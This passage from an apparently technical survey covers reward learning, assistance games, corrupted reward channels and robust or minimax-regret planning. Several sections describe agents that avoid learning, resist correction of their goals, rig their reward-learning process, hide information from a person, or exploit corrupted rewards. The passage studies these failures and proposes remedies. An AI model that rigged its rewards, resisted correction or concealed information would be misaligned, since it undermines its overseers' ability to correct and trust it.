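Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent does this at once, because its value becomes 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens on the board. With γ = 0.9, this value is 10.

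An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it assumes that it will keep playing as it does now. It may therefore make the change by accident and then play badly. A realistic agent predicts that its later self would stop trying to win. It doesn't use the command, because that outcome is worse under its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose optimal actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* had a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value, but the newer theorem does not require that condition. Neither the theorem nor the value definition stops the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because this changes the input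 to the utility function rather than the function itself.

A realistic agent also has a reason to stop learning. Suppose the cleaning robot evaluates future actions by its current average rewards, 5 for the kitchen and 2 for the workshop, but correctly predicts that it will obey whatever the owner tells it. She is about to mention her preference, and listening carries no penalty. The robot expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 if it hears her and 5 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to avoid hearing her. This is a mistake because she asks for the workshop only when cleaning it is worth 4, but the robot still values it at its average of 2.

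Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. It will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal, and it may switch off exploration that lowers its expected utility.

The fixed prior avoids the conflict with learning because the robot's goal never changes. The robot wants to do whatever θ rewards, and the owner's remark changes only its belief about θ. The remark is worth 2 to the robot because it raises the expected return from 5 to 7. But the robot would still resist a designer who tried to replace this goal with one its prior rules out.

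### Learning processes that the agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that gives a probability for each reward function after each complete history. The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any history, the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise the agent can push the result towards a reward that is easier to earn, as it can with the leading question.

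A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's actions merely reveal which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

This is the fixed-prior case. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian's later beliefs equal the current belief on average. Some unriggable processes can still be influenced, and the paper's main example shows why.

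A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking earns 10 and medicine earns 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about its parents:

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either of them reveals the same fact.
- If their answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks.
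- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its reward by choosing whom to ask.

The process is still influenceable when the parents' answers are independent. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if it asks her and certain of medicine if it asks him, so the environment alone does not determine the reward.

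Even an unriggable process can lead to perverse behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent gets the reward if its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

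An agent with a riggable learning process can even accept a certain loss under all its possible reward functions. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker", and that asking her lowers the reward by an extra 1 under both reward functions. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions gives an agent that does.

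They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the counterpart may use a reward that nobody intended. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart uses 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker", and the plain average of the two rewards when they would disagree. These two cases average to the banker reward, which the child adopts after one parent says "banker". The chess agent's counterpart still loses on purpose.

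#### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by replacing the answer the agent gets with the answer it would have got under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes on a piece of paper an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had the agent been switched off, the agent gains nothing by interfering.

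The test used a small grid with money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward, and every step costs 0.1. The default policy walks straight to the mother, so her answer counts as the true reward. In the table, the standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks and remains undecided if it asks neither.

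| Parents' answers | Standard agent: value it expects | Standard agent: true return | Counterfactual agent: true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear her answer before it collects the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them and goes for the money, because it values the money at half of 10 while it is undecided. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer.

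The experiment counts the mother's answer as correct by definition, so it measures the loss from rigging when the default is good. Choosing a good default is difficult outside a gridworld. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must define terms such as "asking" in advance.

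### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds the fixed prior into a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior and see the state and each other's actions. The robot's objective is the person's reward from the start, and it stays the same as the robot learns more about what that reward is.

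Games in which two players share a reward but have different information are generally very hard to solve. They are complete for NEXP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve in exponential time. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. The coordinator then observes the person's action, which is evidence about θ.

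The result is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). An optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the fixed-prior recursion is exact for the team.

Planning can still take a lot of computation. With 5 possible human actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out this exponential growth and proposes a modified update. Most early studies used around ten or fewer values of θ, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version in which the person and the assistant learn separately. It measures their loss against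 a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned.

#### What the robot must know about the person

When the robot sees the person take action a_H, it updates its belief by

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ)

where π_H is the person's policy. The robot therefore needs to know how likely the action would have been under every possible θ. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, the belief update depends on the whole human policy, including what the person would have done with other preferences.

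Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that people should not always act as an expert working alone would. A person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

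They also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone, using 500 randomly drawn rewards. Demonstrations designed to teach led to lower regret than expert demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the person's actions to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expected random actions learned nothing from the demonstrations, and one that expected perfect actions could not distinguish between rewards that led to the same best path.

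A wrong model of the person can undo the benefit of a fixed prior. Suppose the cleaning robot believes that the owner answers leading questions honestly, and asking one lowers the return by only 0.5. The robot values the leading question at 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 and the open question at 6, so it asks the leading one. A robot that set out to rig the answer would make the same choice, though this one has no such intent. The owner says yes, the robot cleans the kitchen, and the average return is 4.5.

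The game also assumes that θ is constant. If the robot can change what the person wants, for example by getting her used to a dirty workshop, the designer again has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

### When the person cannot see everything

In the original assistance game, both players see the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition. The robot's belief about θ is then no longer enough, because each player may know things about the world that the other does not. The simple reduction to a POMDP no longer applies, and finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard again.

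Would an assistant with the right objective ever hide information from the person? An action *interferes* with her observations if another action has the same effects and rewards but gives her strictly more information. If she can also observe everything the assistant observes, at least one optimal solution involves no interference. For example, suppose an assistant is installing software and can switch logging on or leave it off. The installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards gives a reward of 1 if it worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person does best by not running the experiment. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, for an average reward of 0.5, so the optimal assistant switches logging on.

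The answer changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose it knows which versions of a software package are compatible with the person's system, but can communicate only by removing items from the list she sees. In every optimal solution, it then hides the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues show that it no longer needs to do this if it can send her messages without penalty. They also show that in at least one optimal solution, the assistant never interferes if interference is judged by its whole policy. A person who knows the policy learns more from the filtered list than from the full one, because she can infer that the remaining versions are compatible.

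A person who doesn't plan with the assistant in mind gives it further reasons to interfere. If she picks whichever computer she likes best, the assistant may show her a false choice to find out which kind she prefers. She could avoid this by signalling her preference, but she would sometimes have to pick a computer she likes less.

The person's errors also matter. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7, with equal chances, and she picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to its expected reward. If she sees a full manual, she learns the exact difference and earns about 3.86 on average. If she sees a short summary, she learns only which option is better, so its expected advantage is 4, and she earns about 3.93. The assistant therefore shows her the summary. Under a slightly different model of her mistakes, the summary could be the wrong choice.

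In a simulated product choice, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding options let the assistant pass on what it knew but destroyed information that only the person had. The assistant had a stronger incentive to hide options when it had more private information.

### Corrupt reward signals

The agent may also learn from a reward signal that is wrong in some states. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model this with an MDP that has a true reward and an observed reward. In each state, a corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows neither the true reward nor the corruption function.

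One of their examples is a video game much like the boat race in the first section. A trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and scored about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy while losing every race. In their model, the observed reward in the lagoon is high and the true reward is zero. This error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out as random noise would.

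#### Why a belief update cannot help

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can guarantee good performance. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same.

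Suppose a house robot observes a reward of 1 when it stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. In one world, the signal is correct. In another, the shower has damaged the sensor and the cake signal is also wrong, so the true reward is 0 for the shower and 1 for the cake. If the robot spends a fraction x of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − x in the first world and x in the second, so it is at least 0.5 in one of them.

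The robot cannot learn which of the two worlds it is in, because both give every observation the same probability, whatever the robot does. The reward is therefore not identifiable from its observations. If the prior odds were 7 to 3 in favour of a correct signal, they are still 7 to 3 after a million steps.

For the courier robot without feedback, the fixed-prior recursion is still exact, but its result depends entirely on the prior. The resulting policy is to stand in the shower forever, which earns nothing in the mirror world. A designer who knows that water damages sensors can include that in the prior, but the robot cannot discover it from the reward signal.

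#### How much the assumptions have to rule out

An agent can have high regret even under the natural assumption that only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of problems with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises the observed reward has almost the highest possible regret. So does a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. These results hold even though the agent can reach every state, stay in any state, and find high true rewards in many states. With 25 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret approaches 0.96 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

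The Bayesian agent fails because, after it has seen every state, it settles on the one that looks best under its prior. In some other world in the class, the observations are identical but that state has the lowest true reward. This is a worst-case result, but a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior still does best on average.

In their experiments, ordinary learning fails. An agent moves around a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. Each algorithm ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning learns the value of each action by trial and error. Its softmax version picks actions with higher learned values more often, but doesn't always pick the highest.

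| Goal tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Softmax: observed | Softmax: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.671 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.671 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.657 | 0.111 |

Q-learning maximised observed reward and so spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Extra goal tiles made no difference, because each gave a reward of 0.9, less than the corrupt tile's observed reward of 1. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among states with high observed rewards, earned up to 0.765 in true reward with four goal tiles, though its results varied widely between runs.

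#### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the shower damages the sensor, every reading of the shower's reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone from the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good.

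An agent visits two states, at most one of which corrupts the readings made there. It reads a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If it can read each state's reward only from within that state, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If it can read both rewards from each state and gets (0, 1) both times, only (0, 1) is possible, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

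Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five states are enough, since at most two readings can be wrong and the other three agree. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent then learns the true reward in finite expected time, and that a Bayesian agent's average regret per step goes to zero. Evaluations by a supervisor in a secure laboratory or stories that describe many situations could meet this condition. The grid experiments did not test decoupled feedback.

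An assistance game meets the condition only in some cases, because the robot mostly learns from the person's action about states it can reach soon. In one example, the robot always sees the person trying to stay in a certain room. Either she likes it there, or the robot's sensors misread her actions in that room and she wants to leave. The robot would observe the same thing in either case, and it learns nothing from her actions while it is in the other room. If it considers a sensor fault less likely, it stays in the first room forever, which is the worst policy if she wants to leave.

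Decoupling also assumes that the errors depend on where the agent is. If the supervisor is mistaken about the shower, she will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is, and a majority vote will produce that answer too.

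## Planning for the worst reward function in a set

The house robot with the unreliable shower signal cannot find out whether the shower is worth 1 per step and baking a cake 0, or the reverse. A prior would settle the question, but a designer may not trust any prior. She can instead collect the reward functions she considers possible in an uncertainty set R and look for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them:

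max over π of min over r in R of J(π, r)

Here J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r. Researchers call this the max-min problem, and they call an MDP with such a set a robust MDP. The problem resembles a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the reward function in the set that is worst for that policy. The house robot does best by dividing its time equally between shower and cake, which guarantees 0.5 per step, while standing in the shower guarantees nothing. If the true reward function is in the set, the true return is at least the max-min value.

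### Taking the worst case state by state

The obvious way to adapt the Bellman equation is to take the worst reward at each state:

v(s) = maxₐ min over r in R of [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ]

Planning for the worst reward at each state separately can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can either follow a path through two states or take a sure 0.5 elsewhere, with no discounting. One state on the path pays 1 and the other pays 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The path is worth 1 in either case, so the agent should take it. But assuming the worst reward at each state gives the path a value of 0, so the agent takes the 0.5 instead.

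The recursion works backwards from the second state. The worst reward there is 0, so that state has value 0. The worst reward at the first state is also 0, so the whole path has value 0 and the agent takes the 0.5 instead.

The calculation used a different reward function at each state, the one that gives a reward of 0 there and 1 at the other state. No reward function in the set gives 0 at both. The recursion has in effect solved the problem for a larger set of four reward functions, in which each state's reward can be 0 or 1 regardless of the other's.

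The larger set is *rectangular*, meaning that the unknown values at one state can vary independently of those at every other state. If the two rewards are the coordinates of a point, the four reward functions are the corners of a square, and the original set contains only two opposite corners.

When the transitions are known, the recursion can understate the guaranteed return, sometimes severely, but never overstate it, because the larger set contains the original one. If a path has 100 states and all but one unknown state give a reward of 1, the path guarantees a return of 99. The recursion values it at 0 because any single state might be the one that gives no reward.

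Sets of this kind arise from human feedback. If someone rates a whole walk 1 without saying which part she liked, her rating fixes the sum of the rewards but not the individual rewards.

### A linear program over state-action frequencies

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can solve the max-min problem without a recursion. Grand-Clément starts from the fact that a policy's return is linear in the reward. The return is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the policy's state-action frequency.

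The possible frequencies are the non-negative solutions of one equation per state:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in s′. The right side adds the probability of starting there, p₀(s′), to the discounted flow from all states, including s′. Every policy satisfies these equations, even one that uses the whole history. Conversely, any solution μ gives a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_b μ(s, b), which depends only on the current state. Policies that use the history therefore guarantee no more than policies that don't.

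Suppose the set is a list of K reward functions r₁ to r_K. The planner then solves:

- Maximise t,
- subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i from 1 to K, and the equations above.

This is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 candidate reward functions, it has 10,001 unknowns and 1,050 constraints, not counting the requirement that frequencies be nonnegative. It gives the right answer on the two-state path because it adds up each reward function over the whole path before comparing the totals.

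The set of reward functions can also be infinite. If linear inequalities describe the set, a standard transformation again produces a linear program, and many sets with curved boundaries lead to a convex program. These methods do not require the set to be rectangular.

The solution can depend on where the agent starts, as in this example adapted from Grand-Clément. A coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms for a single step, and the rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. The first room gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a bet with reward 2t − 1.

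If the agent were certain to start in the second room, it should refuse the bet, which could lose 1. With the coin toss, refusing guarantees only 0, because the first room gives no reward when t = 1. Accepting the bet half the time guarantees 0.25, whatever t is, because the bet gives the most reward when the first room gives the least.

A recursion that values the second room in isolation cannot find this policy. The agent must also keep to its plan after the toss, because it would refuse the bet if it planned again from the second room.

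### What the agent gains by seeing its rewards

The linear program assumes that the agent chooses actions based on past states and actions, without seeing its rewards. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this assumption can matter. It has one state, two actions and γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which.

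An agent that always takes the same action may earn nothing. One that tosses a coin at every step earns 0.5 per step on average, for a return of 5, and no policy that ignores the rewards guarantees more. If the agent can see its rewards, it can toss a coin for the first action, learn which action is rewarded, and take that action from then on. Its worst-case return rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5.

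The gain disappears if the set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The set then includes a reward function that gives 0.5 for both actions. Under that function the agent earns 5 whatever it does, so seeing the rewards does not help.

The same holds for any compact (closed and bounded) convex set. Grand-Clément proves that such a set contains a reward function under which no policy earns more than the max-min value. Even an agent that knew this reward function from the start could not earn more, so observing rewards cannot raise the guarantee.

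Adding averages of the candidate reward functions to the set is harmless if the agent does not see its rewards, because its return is linear in the reward and the worst case is still one of the original candidates. If the agent does see its rewards, adding averages can turn a problem where it would quickly learn which candidate is true into one where it has nothing to learn. For a courier whose customer wants parcels either at the door or with a neighbour, the designer should therefore keep those two candidates and leave out their averages. The agent then has to plan for what it might learn, as a Bayesian agent does, and the linear program no longer covers all its policies.

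### Unknown transition probabilities

Most research on robust MDPs assumes a known reward and unknown transition probabilities. The linear program fails in that setting because the frequencies depend on the transitions. For example, if an agent must succeed at two steps, with probabilities p and q, to reach a reward, its expected return depends on pq.

Even finding the worst-case return of a single given policy can be NP-hard. In the proof Grand-Clément presents, a traveller moves between n towns and earns 1 each time she is in her home town, where she starts. An opponent tries to keep her away from home for as long as possible by choosing the probability of moving along each road, but the probabilities of the moves into each town must also add up to 1. Her return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the opponent can achieve this bound only if some round trip visits every town exactly once.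 Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-complete.

The condition on moves into a town links the probabilities at different towns, so the set is not rectangular. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that a recursion works when the set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the uncertainty is separate for every state-action pair. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem (2013) studied the larger class of s-rectangular sets, which may link actions within a state but not across states.

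For a compact, convex, s-rectangular set, the solution satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

In each state s, the agent chooses action probabilities π(s), and the opponent responds with the worst transition probabilities for the agent. Each update still shrinks the distance between any two value tables by at least the factor γ, so value iteration converges as before.

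Suppose that running the factory machine from the first section makes it one grade worse with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, instead of exactly 0.5. With two periods to go, running a good machine is worth at least 10 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6) = 16.48, compared with 17.2 before. Running a worn one is worth at least 6 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 6 = 7.62, and servicing it is still worth 9. The policy stays the same, but the guaranteed value is lower.

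With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomise, even if the set is not convex. An s-rectangular set may require random actions, and the optimal probabilities can be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, whole-number rewards and γ = 0.5, the optimal probability of an action is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Because this number is irrational, no linear program with rational inputs could have it as its only solution.

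*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies sets described by linear inequalities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, computing the worst-case return of a fixed rule that maps states to actions takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given return is in NP, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For s-rectangular sets, the paper proves only that the decision problem is in PSPACE. The s-rectangular sets lead to less cautious plans because they give the opponent less freedom, but they are harder to plan with.

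All these results concern discounted returns. For long-run average reward, *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) uses two linked equations, one for the average and one for temporary gains and losses.

### When a robust Bellman equation holds

The robust recursion always converges to a table of values, even if the set is not rectangular. Grand-Clément gives two theorems on when that table contains the right answer. Both concern a compact set of transition probabilities and refer to its convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the set's members.

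- If the agent may randomise, the recursion gives the max-min return for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the convex hull is s-rectangular. The worst case in this theorem ranges over the convex hull.
- If the recursion picks a single action in each state, it gives the max-min return for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the convex hull is (s,a)-rectangular. Here the worst case ranges over the set itself.

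The proofs require a property called simultaneous solvability, which means that for any assignment of payoffs to transitions, a single member of the set is the worst at every state. Otherwise, the recursion combines worst cases that cannot occur together, as it did on the two-state path. Some counterexamples have only one step, so short horizons do not avoid the problem.

The convex hull appears because some members of a set never affect the worst case. Suppose two unknown probabilities can each independently be 0 or 1. Adding the case in which both are 0.5 makes the set non-rectangular, since (0, 0.5) is missing. But the added case lies in the middle of the square formed by the original four and is never strictly worse than all of them, so the recursion stays correct.

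A recursion can still be exact for a particular reward function when the set is not rectangular. Suppose oil quality determines how fast the factory machine deteriorates, and bad oil raises the probability of deterioration to 0.7 in both the good and the worn state. The two probabilities can't vary independently, but bad oil is worst in both states, so taking the worst case at each state gives the right value. If a different lubricant protected good machines and damaged worn ones, the same recursion could assume a different oil in each state, even though the machine uses only one.

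Rectangularity also determines whether one policy can be optimal from every starting distribution. For compact, convex sets with at least two states and two actions, Grand-Clément shows that such a policy exists for all rewards and discount factors exactly when the set is s-rectangular. In the two-room example, where the rewards are unknown, the optimal policy also depends on the starting distribution.

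### What each side may remember

When an agent can learn the transition probabilities as it acts, the robust Bellman equation may give too low a value. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two roads at a fork. One road always leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and both rooms lead back to the fork. The agent does not know which road is which.

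With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin at every visit guarantees a return of about 2.37. An agent that remembers where its first choice led can take the right road on every later visit, which guarantees about 4.29. The set is s-rectangular, because only the transitions at the fork are unknown, but it is not convex. If the set also included roads that lead to either room with equal odds, the agent would have nothing to learn, so memory would not help.

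Memory would also be useless if the opponent could swap the roads before every visit. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish whether each side can base its choices on the current state only, the state and the time, or the whole history. They examine all nine combinations for four kinds of problem.

| Uncertainty set | Agent's actions | Where the robust Bellman equation can fail |
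|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Random or deterministic | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular and convex | Random | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Random | The opponent uses only the state, and the agent also uses time or history |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | The agent uses more information than the opponent |

The equation holds in 31 of the 36 cases. In the other five, the agent can use more information than the opponent, and Wang and colleagues' counterexamples rely on the agent's ability to learn about the opponent's choice.

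An opponent that uses only the state represents an environment with fixed but unknown probabilities, which is often the realistic assumption. For an agent with full memory in such an environment, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores and learns. Its performance approaches the optimum as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows. With a short horizon, exploration may lose too much reward for this result to be a good guide.

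### Rewards and transitions unknown together

If both the rewards and the transitions are unknown, rectangularity is no longer enough. The expected immediate reward is a product of two unknowns, the probability of reaching a next state and the reward for reaching it. Even if the set of possible reward and transition pairs is convex, the set of expected rewards and transitions may not be. For example, if the probability of a move and its reward are both λ, with λ between 0 and 1, the expected reward is λ², so the possible pairs of probability and expected reward lie on a curve and do not form a convex set.

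Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is then NP-hard, even for a convex, s-rectangular set described by linear inequalities. He credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. It uses a network of people, some of whom know each other. The opponent chooses a probability distribution over the people. The agent then moves to one of them at random and receives a penalty equal to the total probability of that person's acquaintances.

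The opponent does the most damage by spreading the probability equally over the largest group whose members all know each other. The expected penalty is then 1 − 1/k for a group of k members, or 0.75 for a group of four. The worst-case return therefore determines the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find.

The difficulty disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because the expected reward then no longer contains the transition probabilities. The robust Bellman equation holds again for a compact, convex, s-rectangular set. But the uncertainty about rewards now has to be rectangular too, which isn't required when the transitions are known. A designer who is considering only a few complete reward functions must either enlarge the set to make it rectangular and accept a more cautious policy, or give up the recursion.

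### The cost of caution

Protecting against the worst case usually lowers the return in other cases. For the courier robot without feedback, always using the door has an expected return of 4 but a worst case of −10. The max-min policy uses the door half the time, which gives an average return of 0 whichever option the customer prefers. This lowers the expected return by 4 but removes a 30 per cent chance of an average loss of 10.

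*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with an urn that contains an unknown share of black balls. Someone draws 50 balls with replacement, guesses the share, and is paid 1 minus the squared error. She can guess the share in her sample, or move that guess a tenth of the way towards one half.

The adjusted guess does better than the plain guess when the true share is near one half, where the sample is least reliable, and worse when the share is near 0 or 1. Its largest expected squared error is about 0.0041, against 0.0050 for the plain guess, so a worst-case planner prefers it. If all shares are equally likely, the plain guess has the smaller average squared error, 0.0033 against 0.0035, so a planner who wants to minimize the average would choose the plain guess.

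The designer can make the policy less cautious by choosing a smaller set. Grand-Clément notes that if a set built from data contains the true transition probabilities with probability 95 per cent, the policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least that probability. The same argument applies to rewards. Another way to make the policy cautious is to use a penalty computed from the data.

A smaller set does not help if one of the remaining reward functions gives every policy a low return. Suppose all rewards are non-negative and the set includes a reward function that is 0 everywhere. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so the max-min criterion ranks all policies equally.

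### Minimax regret

One remedy is to measure a policy's regret under each reward function in the set, which is how far its value falls below that of the best policy for that function. Regan and Boutilier develop this approach in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). A minimax-regret policy makes the largest of these regrets as small as possible. If its largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

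Suppose an agent must choose once between a safe action and a bold one, and there are two candidate reward functions. The safe action has reward 1 under both. The bold action has reward 0 under the first and 10 under the second.

| Policy | Return under first | Return under second | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Bold | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bold with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

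The max-min policy always takes the safe action, so it may miss a gain of 9 to protect a return of 1. The minimax-regret policy takes the bold action 90 per cent of the time. Adding a reward function that is 0 everywhere would make all three policies tie in the max-min column but leave the regret column unchanged, because every policy has zero regret under that function.

Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent must pick one action outright, and a third action is added that pays 20 under the first reward function and −50 under the second. The highest regrets are now 19 for the safe action, 20 for the bold one and 60 for the new one. Adding an action that nobody would choose has switched the choice from the bold action to the safe one.

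Minimizing the largest regret also takes more computation than max-min planning. If each reward can lie anywhere in its own interval, the max-min planner sets every reward to its lowest value and solves an ordinary MDP. The regret planner cannot do this, because the best competing policy changes with the reward function. The largest regret occurs at some combination of interval endpoints, and 30 unknown rewards have more than a billion combinations. If the set is a short list of reward functions, the regret planner can find the best return under each and then solve one linear program.

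*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that computing a minimax-regret policy is intractable in general, and reduces the work by finding the nondominated policies, which are those optimal for some reward function. A policy's maximum regret can always be found by comparing it with a nondominated policy, so the planner can leave all others out of the comparison. An earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier finds the nondominated policies with linear programs, while the 2012 algorithm uses the conditions under which each policy is optimal. Both are practical only if there are few enough nondominated policies.

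The same criterion can protect a learned agent against rare situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in 1,000, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then falls short of the best average return by at most 0.001. Training that allows such a shortfall can produce this mouse, which fails when the cheese is mostly elsewhere.

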